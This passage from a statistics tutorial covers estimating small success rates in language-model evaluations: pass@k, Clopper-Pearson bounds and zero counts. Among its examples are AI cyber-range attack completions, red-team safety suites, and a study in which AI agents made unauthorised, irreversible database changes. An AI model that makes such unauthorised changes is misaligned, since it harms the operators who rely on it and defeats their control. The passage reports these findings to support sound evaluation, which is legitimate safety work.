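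| Success rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Mean of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.998 |
| Formula applied to the average rate | 0.358 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On a graph with a logarithmic scale for k, the curve for a question with a small p is S-shaped. It stays near 0, climbs from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold, and levels off near 1. A smaller p shifts the same curve to the right. The curve for the whole test is the mean of these curves, so it keeps rising slowly as long as the curves for some hard questions have yet to climb. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain why the average over a test approaches 1 much more slowly than the curve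 for any single question, often following a power law in k.

The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the success rates across questions before computing pass@k. Bay and Yearick prove that this result is always too high for k above 1, unless all the questions have the same success rate. The plug-in formula errs in the opposite direction. Both errors occur because pass@k rises more slowly as the success rate increases. Random error spreads out the estimated rates used in the plug-in formula, which lowers the average pass@k, whereas averaging the rates first removes real differences between questions and so raises the result.

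The error can be large on a hard test. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had an average success rate of 0.02% on 140 competitive programming problems. Putting that rate into the formula gives a pass@10,000 of 86%, but the actual figure was 7.1% because the successes were concentrated. The percentages imply that the model wrote roughly 280 correct programs in 1.4 million attempts, all for about ten problems.

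At large k, the model will solve the easy questions anyway, so average pass@k depends mostly on the hard ones, as in Jeong's example with temperature. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five areas, but pass@20 barely changed.

### Large Language Monkeys

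The Gemma-2B figures come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of repeated sampling. It covered five tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in open-source software. For each problem in the first four tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent answers from each of two Llama 3 models and computed pass@k with the unbiased estimator. For SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt involves navigating and editing a codebase over many steps, they made 250 attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

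On SWE-bench Lite, the model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Newer models have since surpassed these scores, but the results still show how much repeated sampling can raise the share of problems solved.

Brown and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.6, chosen after trying four values on 50 of the test problems. Such a high temperature may have lowered the single-attempt score, which would make the rise look steeper. The tests for 34 problems were also unreliable, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. With 250 attempts, there are many chances for a wrong program to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times per program and used the majority result. They found the same trend after dropping the 34 problems.

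In the mathematics tasks the checker compared only final answers, so a model could score by luck or by faulty reasoning. To find out how often this happened, the team read 105 worked solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written on the way to correct answers in school mathematics:

| Success rate on the problem | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
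| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Even on the hardest problems, most of the correct answers followed from sound reasoning. But that evidence is only 12 solutions to four problems, and a success rate in the lowest band could be far above the running example's 0.0012. The check therefore doesn't show that successes that rare would also come from sound reasoning.

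The three remaining solutions in the lowest band are all for one problem whose official answer is wrong. The checker counted them as successes because they matched that answer. The larger Llama model never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only school mathematics problem on which that model scored zero.

Eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 for this task, so top-p truncation may have caused some of the failures.

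### What a user gets without a checker

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k samples is correct. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best sample. Programmers with a good set of tests, or mathematicians with a proof checker, have something close to such an oracle, but most users have to choose one answer without knowing which is correct.

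A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests picked the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer was chosen by highest average log-probability per token.

When there are no tests, a common method is to take the most frequent answer, but this can't recover a rare correct one. In the running example, the correct answer appears 12 times in 10,000 samples, so any wrong answer that appears 13 times beats it. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the vote converges to the model's most probable final answer. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from choosing answers by voting or with a trained scoring model was from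 40.5% to 41.4%.

The gap is smaller when the model is usually right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 answers each. The majority vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%.

An imperfect checker gives results between these extremes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers per question from a small model on school mathematics and added errors to the checker that chose among them. The model's base accuracy was 20.9%. A perfect checker raised it to 77.2%. Accuracy was 53.1% when the checker was wrong 10% of the time and 21.1% when it was wrong half the time. Majority voting, which uses no checker, reached 45.5%.

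For rare answers, the errors that matter most are false acceptances. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, then the chance of ending up with a correct answer can never exceed

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

however many samples the user draws. With p = 0.0012, a checker that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones has a ceiling of about 11%, because it accepts roughly eight wrong answers for each correct one.

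False acceptances also distort the evaluator's count. If the checker wrongly passed one in a thousand wrong answers, 10,000 samples would produce about ten false successes, nearly as many as the twelve successes in the running example. An evaluator who reports a rate this low should read the accepted answers by hand, since there are only twelve.

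## Clopper-Pearson bounds on small rates and zero counts

Even if all twelve accepted answers are correct, such a small count leaves the model's success rate uncertain. A confidence interval is a range of rates compatible with the count. The Clopper-Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid even when the count is small or zero.

### Testing every possible rate

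To find the interval, we suppose that the true rate is some value p and ask whether the observed count would then be surprisingly low or surprisingly high. The number of correct answers in n independent samples, X, follows the binomial distribution from the previous section. Adding up its terms gives the probability of the observed count c or fewer, and of c or more. We reject the supposed rate if either probability is 2.5% or less. For 12 correct answers in 10,000:

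| Supposed rate | Probability of 12 or fewer | Probability of 12 or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.998 | 0.005 | rejected as too low |
| 0.0010 | 0.79 | 0.30 | kept |
| 0.0020 | 0.039 | 0.98 | kept |
| 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.999 | rejected as too high |

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that neither test rejects. Its lower end is the rate at which P(X ≥ c) = 0.025, and its upper end is the rate at which P(X ≤ c) = 0.025. In the running example, the 95% interval for the trained model's success rate is about 0.062% to 0.21%, or between one correct answer in about 1,600 attempts and one in about 480.

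The control's 3 correct answers in 10,000 give an interval from 0.006% to 0.088%. This overlaps slightly with the trained model's interval, but the overlap doesn't show whether the two rates differ. That requires a separate test, covered in a later section.

### The beta form

Software doesn't need to search through rates one by one, because both ends of the interval are quantiles of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Imagine drawing n random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and calling a sample correct if its number is below p. At least c samples are correct exactly when the c-th smallest number is below p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters c and n − c + 1, so P(X ≥ c) equals the probability that such a beta variable is below p. Setting this to 0.025 gives the lower end, and the same argument with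 c + 1 gives the upper end:

lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(c, n − c + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(c + 1, n − c)

The lower bound is 0 when c = 0, and the upper bound is 1 when c = n. In the statistics language R, the bounds for the running example are qbeta(0.025, 12, 9989) and qbeta(0.975, 13, 9988).

An evaluator who needs only an upper bound on the rate can put the whole 5% into one tail. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(c + 1, n − c). Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.01212 for 12 events in 1,600 trials, which can be used to check code.

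### What the 95% refers to

The interval misses the true rate only if the count falls in one of the two rejected tails. Each tail has a probability of at most 2.5%, so over many repetitions of the experiment, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate. This holds for any true rate if the samples are independent and the evaluator fixed n in advance.

The actual probability that the interval contains the true rate, called the coverage, is usually above 95% because counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities rarely add up to exactly 5%. If the true rate were 0.0012, the interval from 10,000 samples would contain it whenever the count was from 6 to 19, which happens 95.8% of the time. At a true rate of 0.00001, the coverage would be 99.5%.

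The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true rate. It is not the probability that this model's rate lies between 0.062% and 0.21%, although Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, note that people often read it that way. Suppose the evaluator had already drawn a million samples from the same model and found 500 correct answers, a rate of 0.05%. The procedure would still have 95% coverage, but nobody who knew about those samples would give this interval a 95% chance of containing the true rate. A probability for p requires a prior, a distribution that describes what was plausible before the test.

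The interval also covers only sampling error, and it applies only to the prompt and decoding settings that produced the samples. It does not account for checker errors. If a checker recognises only half of the correct answers, for example, the true rate could be twice the upper bound.

### When there are no successes

With a count of zero, the upper bound has a simple formula. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the one-sided 95% upper bound U is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

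(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, U is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Scholz suggests using it for n of about 100 or more. The two-sided interval leaves 2.5% for the upper tail, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

| Samples, none correct | One-sided upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of the two-sided interval |
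|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.368% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.03% | 0.0369% |

Had the control produced no correct answers in its 10,000 samples, its success rate could still have been one in about 3,300.

The same problem arose earlier in medicine, where a small trial may find no cases of a rare side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) traces the warning against treating zero events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Later medical authors recommended reporting an upper bound for any complication that had not yet occurred.

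Some people avoid an estimate of exactly zero by pretending the next attempt would have succeeded, which gives 1/(n + 1). Scholz shows that this is a reasonable guess at the rate but a weak upper bound, with a confidence level of only 63%.

An evaluator should choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before seeing the results. If they plan a two-sided 95% interval but switch to the smaller one-sided bound after finding no successes, coverage falls to about 94% for rates close to 3/n.

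A zero count also leaves the lower end of the interval at zero, however many samples the evaluator draws. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson method to harmful outputs sampled at two temperatures, and reports only this trivial lower bound where no harmful output appeared. The paper also criticises the bounds for jumping as samples arrive. If the last of 10,000 samples is the first success, the upper end of the two-sided interval rises from 0.037% to 0.056%. The jump is reasonable, since a success is much stronger evidence about a small rate than one more failure. But someone who watches the bound and stops at a convenient moment will get a misleading result, so the evaluator has to fix n in advance.

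### From success rates to pass@k

For a single question, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p. Applying this formula to the endpoints of a confidence interval for p therefore gives an interval for pass@k with the same coverage.

In the previous section, 2 correct answers in 200 gave an estimated pass@100 of 0.751. The 95% interval for p runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.97. In the running example, pass@1,000 is between 0.46 and 0.88. Its pass@10,000 is 0.998 at the lower end of the interval, so we can be fairly sure that someone with 10,000 attempts would get a correct answer.

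If n samples contain no success, the one-sided 95% upper bound U on p satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so the upper bound on pass@n is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for any n. For example, a model that fails 10,000 times in a row could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 10,000 attempts. Such a model would fail 10,000 times in a row only 5% of the time, but the test can't exclude it at the 95% confidence level.

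For other values of k, the upper bound after n failures is:

upper bound on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

This bound is 26% when k is a tenth of n, and 3% when k is a hundredth. To get it below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 samples for each attempt the user might make, and all of them must fail. For 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 samples.

With no correct answer in 200 samples, the upper bound on pass@100 is 0.78, although the unbiased estimate is 0.

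### Choosing the number of samples

Since a zero count in n samples excludes rates above about 3/n, an evaluator can work backwards from the rate that matters. To exclude a rate of 0.1% at one-sided 95% confidence, the number of samples must satisfy 0.999^n ≤ 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The evaluator therefore needs 2,995 samples without a success, or 4,603 for 99% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, also gives 2,995 as the number of human-written documents that the software must screen without a false alarm. According to the paper, finding no errors in such an audit doesn't predict that there will be none later.

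The plan works only if no sample is correct. If the true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the rate to exclude, 2,995 samples will still include at least one correct answer 26% of the time, and one success raises the upper bound to 0.16%. An evaluator who expects rare successes can draw more samples. With 4,742, the upper bound stays below 0.1% even if one answer is correct, and a model with a true rate of 0.01% produces at most one correct answer 92% of the time.

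Evaluators who want to measure a small rate rather than rule it out should plan for a target number of successes, because when successes are rare, the width of the interval relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. The last column shows how many samples it would take on average to reach the target at a rate of 0.0012.

| Correct answers | Lower end, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end, as a multiple of the estimate | Samples needed |
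|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 | 830 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 2,500 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 83,000 |

The twelve successes in the running example determine the rate to within a factor of about two. Estimating it to within about 20% would require eight times as many samples.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Samples are much more expensive when each attempt is a long task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out complete cyberattacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's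 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the attempts were independent, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are:

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
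| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These intervals are too wide to rank the models, and the rise from 3 to 6 completions could be partly luck. The lower ends matter more for a risk assessment, because even at a success rate of 6.7%, an attacker with ten attempts would have an even chance of completing the range at least once. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects a larger budget to improve the results, so the intervals apply only to that limit.

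The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the model got stuck in the range's office network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The April post doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten, the two-sided interval would run from 0 to 31%, and a model with a success rate of 15% would fail all ten about one time in five.

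Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, used exact intervals in a test of AI agents that operate a company's databases. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded any unauthorised, irreversible change as damage. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of its 32 runs, which gives an interval of 5% to 33%. A single run of that task would miss the problem about 84% of the time.

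On fourteen of the other tasks, however, each model had only eight runs. With no damage in eight runs, the two-sided interval for the damage rate is 0 to 37%, which is wider than the interval for the task where damage occurred. One damaging task in 20 is therefore a minimum.

### Why some intervals collapse at zero

The most familiar confidence interval uses a normal approximation. With an observed rate of r = c/n, it is:

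r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If there are no successes, r = 0 and the square root is 0, so the interval is a single point at zero. The formula uses the sample to estimate how much results vary, and an all-zero sample has no variation. The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages differ. When every observed result is a failure, every new sample has an average of zero.

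Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Its coverage is much lower at very small rates. If p = 0.0012, 100 samples contain no success 89% of the time. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most 11%.

Three alternatives avoid the collapse. The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it computes the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate r. It contains every p that differs from r by at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When all n samples fail, its upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

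A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the distribution of p after the test is Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). The middle 95% of this distribution is the 95% credible interval. The Jeffreys interval uses the prior Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, so the distribution after the test is Beta(c + ½, n − c + ½). By convention, the lower end of the Jeffreys interval is 0 when there are no successes.

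| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 0 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 30.8% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 0 to 0.037% | 0.062% to 0.210% |
| Wilson | 0 to 27.8% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 0 to 0.038% | 0.069% to 0.210% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 21.7% | 9.3% to 60.6% | 0 to 0.025% | 0.066% to 0.203% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28.5% | 10.9% to 61.0% | 0.0003% to 0.037% | 0.069% to 0.210% |
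| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 0 to 0 | 0.052% to 0.188% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 60% | 0 to 0 | 0.060% to 0.190% |

The interval with a uniform prior starts above zero even when there were no successes, because it always excludes the lowest 2.5% of the distribution. A one-sided credible bound makes more sense for a zero count. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound. With this prior, an evaluator who finds no success in 10,000 samples can claim a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%.

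A uniform prior is an odd choice for a question that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding. It assigns 99.9% probability to success rates above 0.1% before the test begins. A prior with more weight near zero would lower the bound, as the Jeffreys interval does. When there are few successes, different priors will give noticeably different results.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend ranking models by Bayesian estimates with credible intervals instead of pass@k. They found that these rankings stabilized with fewer samples than rankings by pass@k. Evaluators still need pass@k when they want to know what someone could achieve with many attempts. They can convert the ends of a credible interval to pass@k in the same way as those of a Clopper-Pearson interval.

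### Is Clopper-Pearson too wide?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and call Clopper-Pearson overly conservative, meaning that its coverage exceeds 95% and its intervals are wider than necessary. This criticism is reasonable for small tests with moderate success rates. With 3 successes in 10, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 18% wider than the Wilson interval.

At the rates that matter here, the Clopper-Pearson interval has almost no extra width. For 12 successes in 10,000 samples, it is about 5% wider than the Wilson interval, and all of the difference is at the lower end. For zero successes in 10,000, the Wilson interval is wider. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the methods over a range of sample sizes and calls the disadvantage of Clopper-Pearson modest, although it favors a variant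 of the Wilson interval for its simplicity.

The Wilson interval also misses the true rate too often when that rate is very small. If the true success rate is 0.0000176 and the evaluator draws 10,000 samples, there is about a 16% chance of at least one success. Even one success puts the lower end of the Wilson interval just above the true rate, so its coverage is only 84%, compared with 98.6% for Clopper-Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues would hardly have seen this effect, because in their main comparison they drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and almost none were this small.

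A lower bound that is too high can make one lucky answer look like evidence of an ability, and an upper bound that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for rare events such as accidents and regards any extra coverage as a bonus. Clopper-Pearson also seems the better choice here, because its coverage guarantee holds at every rate and the drawback is small.

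### Clean results in safety tests

Red-team evaluations, which try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, often end with no harmful outputs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the probability that a model with a nonzero rate p of harmful outputs produces none in n independent trials. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, and it equals (1 − p)^n.

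Kaur applied the formula to eight published test suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand trials would produce none on AdvBench 59% of the time. On the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, the same model would produce none 12% of the time. None of the eight has the 2,995 prompts needed to bring this chance below 5%. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, however, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

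The calculation depends only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so it doesn't measure the quality of the suites. One suite measures whether a model refuses harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so neither tests for harmful output. Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes zero harmful outputs less informative than they would be from the same number of independent prompts.

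A false certification probability of 59% is the probability that a model with a given rate of harm produces none during the test, not the probability that a model that produced none is harmful. The second probability again depends on a prior. For example, suppose a model either produces harm once in a thousand trials or never does, and both seem equally likely before the test. After 520 trials without harm, the probability that it is the harmful kind falls from 50% to 37%. After 2,995, it falls to just under 5%.

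Kaur compares two rates that are closer together, 0.1% and 0.05%. A zero count on AdvBench is only 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. Halving the odds in favour of the higher rate would take 1,386 trials with no events.

### How developers report zeros

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers describe their safety tests. Only one result in all nine came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Readers can't compute an interval if either number is missing. The review is preliminary, and documents from other developers might include both numbers more often.

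Exact numbers can still be ambiguous if the count and the total refer to different things. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the fraction of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt at T = 1, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. The success rate per sampled response, p, is therefore unknown. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would be wrong, because several responses to the same prompt may have been harmful.

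Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact count, the exact number of trials, what counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. It also includes how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the ability. Without that success rate, a zero might only show that the test could not detect the ability.

For a single question and a fixed number of samples, an evaluator who found no correct answers could write:

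> None of 10,000 sampled answers to this question was correct. We chose the number of samples in advance and drew them independently at T = 1 without truncation. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the success rate is 0.030%, or one correct answer in about 3,300 attempts. Someone who makes thousands of attempts could still have a substantial chance of success.

In a table, "0/10,000 (95% upper bound 0.030%)" is enough. "0%" omits the number of samples, and "the model cannot answer this question" is too strong, because no finite number of failures can show that. "We observed no correct answers" is accurate but needs the number of attempts, since the upper bound is 26% after 10 attempts and 0.03% after 10,000.

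A zero under greedy decoding has no Clopper-Pearson upper bound, because repeating the run adds no independent trials. The report should state that the greedy answer was wrong and give the sampled count separately.

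## Many questions, repeated searches and stopping at the first success

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that every sample has the same chance of success, that samples are independent, and that the evaluator chose the number of samples in advance. These assumptions often fail because questions differ in difficulty, evaluators try several prompts and report the best one, and some stop sampling at the first correct answer.

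### One solved question among a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions 100 times each, and 50 of the 10,000 answers are correct. If we assume every answer has the same chance of being correct, the estimated success rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.37% to 0.66%.

Now suppose that all 50 correct answers are for the same question. The model's success rate on that question is about 50% (interval 40% to 60%). On each of the other 99 questions it has 0 successes in 100, and the two-sided interval is 0 to 3.6%. The pooled interval is therefore far too low for the solved question and far too narrow for the others. Pooling also gives a poor forecast of pass@100, because a rate of 0.5% on every question would give 39%, while estimating it question by question gives 1%.

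The limit of 3.6% applies to one question at a time. With 100 questions, some of the intervals will probably miss the true success rate. To be 95% confident that all 100 intervals contain it, the evaluator has to divide the error allowed in each tail by 100, which raises the upper end for a question with no successes to 8.0%.

Pooling answers across questions can mislead even when all 10,000 are wrong. The one-sided upper bound on the average success rate is then 0.03%, but the model could still succeed 3% of the time on one question and never on the other 99.

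### Three rates to estimate

An evaluator could use these samples to estimate the success rate on one question, the mean rate over the test's 100 questions, or the mean rate over a larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) calls the mean over a fixed test "benchmark accuracy" and the mean over a population "generalized accuracy".

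| Rate to estimate | Estimate | 95% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solved question | 50% | 40% to 60% | Clopper-Pearson, 100 samples |
| One unsolved question | 0% | 0 to 3.6% | Clopper-Pearson, 100 samples |
| Mean over these 100 questions | 0.5% | 0.37% to 0.66% | Clopper-Pearson, 10,000 samples |
| Mean over a population of questions | 0.5% | 0 to 1.5% | Bootstrap by question |

The pooled interval is acceptable for the mean over a fixed test if every question has the same number of samples. It's a little too wide, because the total count varies less when the questions differ in difficulty than when they all share one rate. Here nearly all the variation comes from the solved question, whose count has a standard deviation of 5. If all 10,000 samples shared one rate and the mean count were the same, the standard deviation would be about 7.

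An estimate of the mean over a population of questions depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If the model could solve 1% of the questions in the population, a random test of 100 would contain no solvable questions 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Taking more samples per question would not reduce this uncertainty.

### Questions as the unit of sampling

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test's average score into two parts. With m questions and K samples per question:

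variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / m

Increasing K shrinks only the second part, which in the example is already about 1% of the total. Even a million samples per question would leave the standard error almost unchanged, so the evaluator needs more questions to reduce it.

To get the right standard error, we can average the samples for each question and calculate the error from the spread of the 100 averages. This gives 0.5 percentage points. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent gives 0.07, which is too small, and Miller warns against it for this reason.

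The same problem arises when the questions come in groups. Miller computed clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group, for Anthropic models on several tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a test of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one.

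The evaluator can also bootstrap by question. This means repeatedly drawing 100 questions from the test with replacement, keeping all the samples for each question together, and recording the average each time. The solved question may appear in a draw several times or not at all, and each appearance adds 0.5 percentage points to the average. The middle 95% of the averages run from 0 to 1.5%.

This bootstrap interval is probably too narrow, because it depends on a single solved question. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 solved question in 100 is 0.03% to 5.4%. If the model solves about 5.4% of the question population half the time and the rest never, its mean rate is 2.7%, well above the upper end of the bootstrap interval. If the test had contained no solvable question, the bootstrap interval would have been a single point at zero.

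A beta-binomial model describes the differences between questions explicitly. It assumes that each question has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ, and that the count for a question is binomial given its rate. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use, the rate for question i is:

p_i ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A large d means that the questions have similar rates, and a small d means that most rates are close to 0 or 1. Two samples for the same question have a correlation of 1/(d + 1), so the variance of a count from K samples is 1 + (K − 1)/(d + 1) times the binomial variance. Matching the variance in the example gives d ≈ 1, so this factor is about 50, and the 10,000 samples give about as much information about θ as 200 independent ones.

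Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests and found that ordinary and clustered normal intervals both had too little coverage when the tests were small. Bayesian intervals from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that it assumes. They also tried data from other priors and found that it generally still did at least as well as the normal intervals. But a beta distribution may be the wrong shape for the true rates, and with a single solved question an evaluator can't check this. (A later section covers beta-binomial forecasts of pass@k beyond the number of samples drawn.)

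### Trying many settings

An evaluator who suspects a latent capability will usually try several prompts and temperatures. Suppose they test 20 settings at the 5% significance level on a model that can only guess. If the tests are independent and each has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The highest count will also exaggerate the success rate. If a model guesses correctly three times in 10,000 on average at every setting, and an evaluator draws 10,000 samples at each of 20 settings, the highest count will be 7 or more about half the time. An estimate based only on that count would be more than twice the true rate.

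The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of settings. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false finding is at most 5% even if the tests are not independent. For intervals, the evaluator raises the confidence level from 95% to 99.75%. If 12 correct answers in 10,000 had been the best of 20 results, the corrected interval would run from about 0.04% to 0.27%, instead of 0.06% to 0.21%. The Holm procedure finds more true effects with the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model were only guessing.)

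The correction has to count every setting the evaluator tried, even those they dropped after a few hundred samples. People often don't keep such a list, so it's usually better to choose the settings on different data. The evaluator can try any number of prompts and temperatures on one set of questions, pick the best, and then run it once on a separate set. The result on the second set needs no correction for the search, because its answers didn't influence the choice. Brown and colleagues tuned their temperature on some of the test problems, so their SWE-bench Lite score may be slightly too high.

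With a single question, as in the running example, there is no second set of questions. The evaluator can search with one batch of samples and count successes only in a new batch at the chosen setting. This gives a valid estimate of the success rate at that setting, but the prompt may suit only that question. The prompt may also contain a hint, in which case a control model given the same prompt would also do better.

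### Stopping at a success

Sampling until a set number of successes appears is called inverse binomial sampling. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces it to a 1945 paper by Haldane. The evaluator fixes the number of successes, r, and the number of samples, K, is random. The last sample is always a success, and the other r − 1 successes can be anywhere among the first K − 1 samples, so:

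P(K = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) p^r (1 − p)^(n−r)

On average, K is r/p.

The obvious estimate of the success rate, r/K, is too high on average. For r = 1 its expected value is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), which is 0.0081 when p = 0.0012, nearly seven times the true rate. Most runs give estimates much closer to the truth, but occasionally a success within the first few samples gives a very high estimate, which raises the average. For r = 2 the average estimate is about twice the true rate, and for r = 12 it is about 9% too high.

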